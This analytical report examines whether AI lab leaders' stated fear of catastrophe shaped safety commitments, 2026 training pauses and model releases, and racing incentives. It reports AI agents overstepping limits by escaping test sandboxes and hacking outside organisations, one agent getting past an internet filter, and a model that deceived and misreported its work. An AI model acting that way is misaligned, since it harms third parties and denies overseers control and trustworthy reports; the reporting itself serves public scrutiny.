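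Labs with better reputations have also slipped. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The White House commitment covered significant new models, so both explanations may be correct. They also show that a lab has a lot of leeway when it decides for itself which releases the commitment covers.

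### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most demanding promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023 grouped its safeguards against misuse and theft into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last and meant for more capable models. The company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it progressed faster than it could meet the safety requirements (quoted in PC Gamer). It specified the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and beyond largely undefined.

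Anthropic kept its promise at the third level. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it put the safeguards in place even when its tests were ambiguous. It also says the burden of doing so was reasonable, so the episode is evidence of good faith but not of willingness to make a large sacrifice.

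The company had meanwhile been loosening the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records these steps:

- In October 2024 it went from full evaluations every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had crowded out work on better tests. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards.
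- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
- On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders. Its reasoning was that few employees could steal a model, and that theft was not the likeliest route to disaster.

Each change came with a plausible reason. But Anthropic made the last one in the same month that it had to meet the ASL-3 standard, so it looks uncomfortably as if the company weakened the standard to make it easier to meet.

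Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay if necessary to match them. Neither promise covers the situation in which a race is most dangerous, when several labs are level and one of them is careless.

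Anthropic replaced the old promise with safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and with reports on its models' risks, published every three to six months and in some cases reviewed by outsiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect less than six weeks later.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. The highest safety levels might be impossible for any company to meet alone, and Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states is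 "currently not possible". If one careful lab stopped, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Critics answer that the promise was valuable because it did not depend on what anyone else did. One reviewer for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers complained that if every lab may relax its rules when a competitor does, all of them can relax together. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) added that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

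The critics are right that little of this was news. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that one company would probably find the later safeguards difficult or impossible to implement, and hoped governments would have stepped in by the time they were needed. It also had competitors in 2023. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not meet its own standard, then withdrew the promise when that began to look likely. It may be right about the effects of pausing alone, but a lab could use the same argument about competitors to abandon almost any promise that would put it at a disadvantage, since it will nearly always have a competitor.

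Anthropic at least withdrew the promise openly rather than breaking it in secret, which gave employees and legislators a chance to object. Anthropic says that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It is also unfair to blame Anthropic for the whole retreat, because OpenAI had written in its own framework in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

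The policy did some good that lasted after the promise ended. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and the idea helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. This gives a voluntary document some legal force, though the fine is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size.

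### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 published safety frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. A firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". The median score was 18%. A framework that combined the best passage from each company would have scored 54%, so the labs could improve a great deal by copying one another. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept.

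These scores rate only the text of each company's framework. Anthropic came first with 34%, but for a version of its policy that still contained the promise to pause. xAI scored 50% for the tone its leaders set on risk, the same as Anthropic, while Google DeepMind scored 10%. xAI got that score because its framework has several sentences about taking safety seriously. The Future of Life Institute, which looked beyond the framework, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

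The institute's index is closer to a measure of conduct, although it rests on expert opinion. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire. Seven academics and campaigners then gave each company letter grades in up to six areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. An incident can therefore lower a company's grade even if its documents are good. xAI failed on current harms after people used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

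The reviewers had to assume that what the companies said about themselves was true, because they could not verify it. They may also share the institute's outlook. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to do either. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, and Fortune (2025) reported that the grades in that area were also Ds and Fs in the previous edition. Such low grades reflect the reviewers' view of the whole industry more than differences between its leaders.

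| Lab | White House commitments, from public documents to 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Text of safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Expert grades, mid-2026, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (Google) | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

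### Whether worried leaders did better

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and all three were running their labs when the assessors compiled these scores. Zuckerberg did not sign, so Meta is the natural comparison. On average, the three labs beat Meta by 13 percentage points on the White House commitments, which is four questions out of 30. They also averaged 8 points more than Meta on the text of their frameworks, although Google DeepMind's scored slightly lower than Meta's. On the index, their average was one letter grade higher.

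Musk warned early about AI risk, but xAI comes last of the five companies on both measures that include it. If he counts as a sympathetic leader, that group's average lead over Meta shrinks from 8 points to 5 on frameworks and from 1.0 to 0.6 on the index. With so few companies, reclassifying one leader can reduce the lead by about 40%.

The largest gap in the White House scores is between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, which averaged 74.4%, and the other ten signatories, which averaged 40.7%. This gap has no obvious connection with fear of extinction. Amazon, whose chief executive did not sign the extinction statement either, belongs to the forum and scored the same as Meta. The forum publishes technical advice on meeting such commitments, and its members are mostly large companies with staff to write the documents. Wang and colleagues also found that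 the first companies to sign scored higher than later ones, and suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better.

The law also seems to matter. The Future of Life Institute found that labs, including Meta and xAI, published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between editions of the institute's ranking, though there was no sign that Zuckerberg had become worried about AI.

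Leadership may still have an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ many people who study the dangers of AI, and labs score higher on the index for publishing safety research and supporting outside researchers. These people may have joined because a founder shared their worry. If so, a leader's beliefs improve the scores through hiring, and could keep doing so for some time after the leader left or changed his mind.

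Labs with worried leaders did no better on the most demanding promises, though. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own. Counting broken promises is a little unfair to worried leaders, because a lab that promises less has less to break. Meta, for example, never offered a fifth of its computing power to alignment. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if fear of extinction makes a leader more willing to test models, publish the results and pay for safety research, but not much more willing to fall behind a competitor.

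## How decisions to pause, delay or release were made

In 2026 several labs stopped training runs or held back models they had already built. These decisions are better evidence than written policies of whether the labs' leaders take existential risk seriously, because each time the lab gave up time or revenue that a rival might have used. Outsiders know a fair amount about what prompted the decisions, less about how much the labs gave up, and very little about who made the decisions.

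### Two early releases

OpenAI's earlier record on release decisions was poor. In late 2022 Microsoft, then its main investor, tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve such releases. When the New York Times reported the test in June 2024, Microsoft first denied it and then confirmed it. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee rather than from him. Because Microsoft ran the test, the episode is better evidence of how easily a company could bypass the procedure than of Altman's own appetite for risk, though it was his job to tell his directors.

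OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported two months later that the company had squeezed safety testing into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testers knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. When managers set a launch date before testing is finished, a tester who finds a problem has to argue for a delay.

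### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. Some escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, Fortune (2026) reported.

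OpenAI had been monitoring the experiments it considered riskiest, but not every experiment in which a model could use tools. It later wrote that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack. If so, the company had safeguarded its public products more carefully than its own tests.

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could restart. A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter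 security requirements.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August. It describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller experiments gave more evidence that the model would behave. It restarted that run on 28 August.

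An accident and a written rule both contributed to the decision. The attack made it hard to deny that the existing safeguards were weak. The August test results then triggered a requirement in the Preparedness Framework that a model reaching the Critical level have stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring now takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. According to TheWrap, Brockman said in November that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August. These are substantial commitments, but OpenAI has not said what the paused training would have produced or how much later its models arrived as a result.

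The August account also describes a procedure for stopping an individual experiment. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff can follow this rule whether or not Altman is worried. But it applies to one experiment at a time and doesn't cover when to stop developing a more capable model.

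### The release of GPT-6 Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, the model had found and used two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company would still release Astra, because its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Over the preceding weeks, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested those safeguards.

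OpenAI's case for going ahead depended on tests of Astra's restraint, which the company had designed and run itself. One set, modelled on the July attack, gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took that chance in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI was relying on other defences, including classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, to stop the roughly one in twelve that Astra did not refuse.

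The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September was only partly restricted. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Other customers could expect the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on the day of release, called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

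Astra was released only 27 days after the first warning about its abilities. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He was writing about future scaling, so he could believe this and still consider Astra safe to sell, but he evidently thought labs would soon have to solve these problems or slow down.

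### September's halt and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped again later that month, saying it would temporarily halt training of its top models on tasks that involved outside tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The Press Trust of India traced the halt to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it had more safeguards, but gave no date. The August measures had not prevented another escape, which is a reason to doubt that two weeks had been long enough.

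On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The Free Press Journal adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

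This is the clearest case of a lab giving up a finished product because of test results. The model had not yet harmed any customer. OpenAI made the announcement the day before its developer conference, an awkward time to have nothing to show. In 2024, by contrast, the company rushed GPT-4o's tests to keep a launch date. OpenAI also held back even though its closest rival, Anthropic, had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier.

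However, OpenAI gave up less than the cancellation of a flagship model might suggest. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. OpenAI had added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A company unconcerned about extinction might also have shelved the cancelled model, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product.

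### Who decided at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's formal process, as Goryachev describes it, management decides on releases after hearing from the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can order the company to halt a release. OpenAI made it an independent oversight body in 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

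No public evidence shows that the committee delayed, altered or refused any release in 2026. The August and September accounts quoted above mention neither the committee nor the board, and describe each decision as something "we" did. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the committee had the final say over releases, including Astra's. But it also reported that Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

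The committee's silence doesn't show that it failed. If it had studied the evidence and agreed with management, it would have left much the same record as if it had done nothing. It might also have insisted on a delay in private. Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, too late for Astra's release but in time for the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. No published account connects him with that decision, so his arrival doesn't help settle whether the committee failed. When he joined, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level.

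OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, came closer to explaining how these decisions were made. It cited the September halt and the withheld model as examples of caution, and said that the Safety Advisory Group may review such determinations, with the Safety and Security Committee overseeing them. This wording leaves open whether either body did so in these cases. Executives such as Jain explained the decisions to the press.

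### Anthropic before the November delay

Anthropic's longest delay came earlier. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its strongest model, Claude Mythos, from February to June 2026. In April Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release to the public, and an unauthorised group got access to it the same day. In October Amodei wrote on X that by waiting, Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

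The Mythos delay matters because it started months before the attack on Hugging Face. It also outlasted Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company withdrew in February, so its leaders showed some restraint that the promise no longer required. But the estimate of the delay's cost comes from Amodei, who gave it shortly before Anthropic published its prospectus. The Next Web points out that Anthropic called for an industry slowdown and then released the model anyway.

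The summer's pauses followed accidents. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, longer than OpenAI's two-week pause.

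Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause covered only some training environments, which Anthropic stopped using while it added real-time monitoring and made the sandboxes (sealed-off systems for running experiments) harder to escape. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped building new features. Each reassigned team had to meet specified security criteria before it could go back. This is better than setting a fixed number of days, which a team could wait out without fixing anything. But Anthropic disclosed the pause only at the end of August, so for most of the pause nobody outside the company could have checked it.

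### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. He said no security incident led to the decision and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the work is not good enough by January, the company will wait longer.

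Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists what Anthropic is doing during the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters that would make the model's weights harder to steal. Many of these measures protect Anthropic's property as well as the public, so a company worried only about industrial espionage would want them too.

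Anthropic added two other restrictions. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, though safety research can start sooner. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" caused by holding models back, both inside the company and commercially. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the release restriction covers only some models and that smaller-scale research and development will continue.

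Sceptics have reason to question how much stopped. Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos, its top models, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches objects that the delay affected a training run outsiders cannot see, while the products that bring in money this quarter arrived on schedule. The blogger makes a similar complaint about the 14-day rule, since Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and has not promised to publish a log of who used the new model for what. Embedded evaluators might be able to check this, but Mowshowitz notes that the labs have not given them the full employee-like access they promised.

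Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% that day, after falling the week before, though purchases by index funds may account for part of the rise. If investors thought the delay would seriously weaken the company, other reasons to buy outweighed that concern.

There is no more evidence of outside control at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The Associated Press, CNN and Bloomberg accounts of the delay, as carried by WSOC-TV, Scripps News and The Business Times, attribute it to Amodei or to the company. None reports that the board voted on it, or that the company consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the board. The only decision in which the board's role is documented loosened the company's rules. The directors and Amodei unanimously approved the February policy that dropped the promise to pause, according to *Time*'s report, quoted on Slashdot.

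### Meta and Google

Meta also delayed its Muse model. Zuckerberg said in September that the reasons were safety and security, ETV Bharat reported, but he also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. On 5 August, Meta had disclosed that Muse hacked another company while Irregular, a security start-up, was testing it. Meta blamed a mistake in the test's configuration, which had given the model access to the internet. Zuckerberg did not say publicly who decided on the delay or what it cost, and it is unclear how much of the delay was spent fixing the problem the accident exposed.

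Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. Its reasons and the names of the people who decided are not public. The restriction did not delay the rest of the series for long. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals.

Google also had a reason to pause. In May its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test of its hacking abilities. Google did not disclose this until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. There is no public sign that the company halted any training in between. Hassabis, who had signed the statement on extinction, was still chief executive of Google DeepMind when the break-ins happened.

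### The delays compared with the gap between rivals

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The table counts "a few months" as 13 weeks and shows how much of that lead each delay would use up if rivals continued at full speed. It leaves out delays of unknown length.

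| Decision in 2026 | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | about 4 months | about 130% | its own judgement that the model was dangerous |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | about 15% | the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results |
| OpenAI holds its largest training run until 28 August | 5½ weeks, if the hold began when it disclosed the attack | about 40% | the same |
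| Anthropic postpones pretraining | at least 6 weeks | at least 46% | a higher safety standard, with no particular incident |

These percentages probably overstate how far the summer's pauses set each company back. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have if its rival had continued at full speed. As far as anyone knows, they did not coordinate this, and Anthropic announced its pause only after OpenAI's had ended. Each may have believed that it alone was slowing down. Altman complained in November about racing in "the fog of war", where neither company knows what the other is doing.

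A delay to pretraining may also set a lab back by less than the length of the delay, because engineers can use the time to improve the data and methods they will train with. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, so it may make up some of the six weeks through a better model or a quicker run in January.

But a delay holds back more when progress is faster. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as a year ago, as Model Evaluation and Threat Research estimated, a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, which makes the equivalent delay 8 to 18 weeks. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's two weeks were more than a token gesture. Whether they gave the safety teams enough time depends on how long the repairs take, and September's escape suggests that they were taking longer than OpenAI had allowed.

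Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, which is longer than any of these delays. The four months for Mythos are between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter. A leader who cites Chinese competition as a reason not to wait longer than six weeks would need to explain why a lead of that size does not allow a longer delay.

### Real costs, or caution after the damage

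On a generous reading, leaders who had talked about danger for years finally gave up training time, computing power and hundreds of engineers to reduce it, and OpenAI gave up a finished model. The federal government was not forcing them. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because China would not. OpenAI also ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety, although a lawsuit from California's attorney general over the Hugging Face attack would have made a share sale awkward then anyway.

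The less generous reading is that they acted only after something had gone wrong, and for as short a time as they could. The pauses of August and September fit this well. Companies whose products have broken into other people's computers face lawsuits, frightened customers and investigators. They would want to fix the fault before running those products again even if they saw no existential risk, just as an airline grounds a faulty aircraft. Meta's Zuckerberg also delayed a model after an accident, despite years of playing down the larger danger. The summer's pauses are therefore weak evidence that fear of extinction changed what anyone did.

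Mythos, GPT-6.1 Astra and the January training run are stronger evidence, because in each case the lab held back without an accident involving that model. All three came from the two companies whose leaders have warned most urgently in 2026. Each case has a possible commercial explanation, such as theft of the weights or an unreliable product, but each would need a different one. The simpler explanation is that Altman and Amodei will now accept delays of weeks, and occasionally months, for safety. Google's conduct after its May break-ins shows that this is not true of every lab whose leader signed the statement on extinction.

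But Altman and Amodei made these choices from a strong position. In September, Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that other companies would struggle to catch up. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding back Mythos, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while still selling a model it had called a new level of capability. Neither company has yet held back a model that it needed to catch up with the other.

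## Why a worried leader may still press ahead

A leader can sincerely fear AI and still decide to build it, usually because they think a less careful lab will build the same thing if theirs stops. Altman made this argument about Google in his 2015 email to Musk. Amodei worries about governments, and writes that staying out of AI either denies people its benefits or leaves it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

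### "If we stop, someone less careful will do it"

The argument for pressing ahead depends on a few probabilities, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful lab builds the decisive system first, and 20% if its only rival does. If the careful lab stays in the race and has even odds of being first, the overall risk is 15%. If its leader pulls out on principle, the rival will certainly be first, and the risk rises to 20%.

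However, staying may speed up the race, because each lab has a rival to beat and less time for testing. Suppose this adds 6 points to both labs' risks, raising them to 16% and 26%. The average is then 21%, slightly worse than the 20% from leaving, even though the careful lab is still 10 points safer than its rival. In general, staying helps only if the lab's chance of being first, multiplied by the gap between the two labs' risks, is larger than the risk it adds by speeding up the race. In this example, half of the 10-point gap is 5 points, so staying does harm if it adds more than that.

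Every lab can use this argument. If two leaders each put their own lab's risk at 10% and the other's at 20%, both will stay in the race believing they make it safer, and at least one of them is wrong.

Even when the argument succeeds, it justifies taking part rather than going as fast as possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about governments, defines racing as acting chiefly to reach AGI before others do. Someone who races in this sense avoids any rule that might slow them down. A lab could stay near the frontier, so that its rival isn't alone there, and still accept such rules.

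The labs could also slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). By November Amodei was calling a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so he might not support one even with an enforceable agreement.

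### A model of the race

A race can become dangerous even if none of the competitors is reckless. Three researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute showed how in a simple mathematical model, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published as *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
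- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as disaster.

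At the model's Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally safe rival, is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes disaster slightly more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), and the probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

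When teams know only their own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the strongest team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to the same maximum, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut precautions and overtake it.

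The table gives the probability of disaster under these formulas when μ is 1, meaning that the largest possible advantage in skill is worth as much as dropping every precaution. This value is arbitrary, so the comparisons matter more than the percentages.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
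| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Less enmity between teams also reduces the danger. More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to gamble.

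A leader's fear of extinction should matter by reducing his enmity towards rivals. If he mainly wants humanity to survive, a rival's safe success should please him nearly as much as his own, which means his *e* is close to 0. But a leader who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as a disaster has an *e* close to 1 towards Chinese labs, however much he fears AI. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, how badly the runner-up wants to win limits how careful the strongest team can be. A worried leader who intends to stay ahead can therefore be only as careful as a less worried rival allows.

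### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, so they did not work out what happens when one frightened leader faces several ambitious ones. They acknowledged this and suggested letting enmity vary between teams as a refinement. The teams in their model also cannot leave the race or make a deal. In the online discussion *ai arms race*, readers pointed out that the model has no government regulator, and that a team may need some kinds of safety just to make its system work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on pledges to share extreme profits, notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all firms equally, which is reasonable for extinction but not for an accident that ruins one company.

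The model also leaves out time, since each team chooses only once. *To regulate or not* (2019) added a series of development steps, which careless teams complete faster and more cheaply, but in that paper the disaster harms only the careless team.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the labs' situation, although it has only two firms. Each firm keeps improving its technology until it stops for good. Better technology brings more profit but raises the chance, at each moment, of a disaster that ends profits for both. A firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage increase in its profit is larger than that chance. If each can see at once when the other stops, both will have stopped by the point where a firm would no longer gain by continuing even if its rival had stopped. If each finds out only after a long delay, they may race until the disaster happens, although both would have preferred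 to stop together. The same thing happens if each thinks the other is probably the kind of firm that never stops.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, information about a rival's capability makes things worse because it gives a lab a reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's paper, information mostly helps because learning that a rival has stopped gives a lab a reason to stop too. Embedded evaluators would be most useful for showing whether a rival has stopped. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that when trust is moderate, getting this news faster can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

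*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that, if coming first is valuable enough, the players in its model deploy early however large the shared catastrophe is. Even terror would not change what a leader in that position does. Real leaders have had a little more freedom, as the pauses of August 2026 showed.

### Money the labs have already promised

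These models treat the prize for winning as given, but a lab's contracts can also make slowing down more expensive. Anthropic's prospectus shows that by 10 November the company had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and some running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. If sales stopped growing, the payments due that year would alone slightly exceed Anthropic's revenue.

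Anthropic could avoid some of the payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total came with conditions or termination rights, so about three-quarters had neither. A draft prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* says of one contract: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

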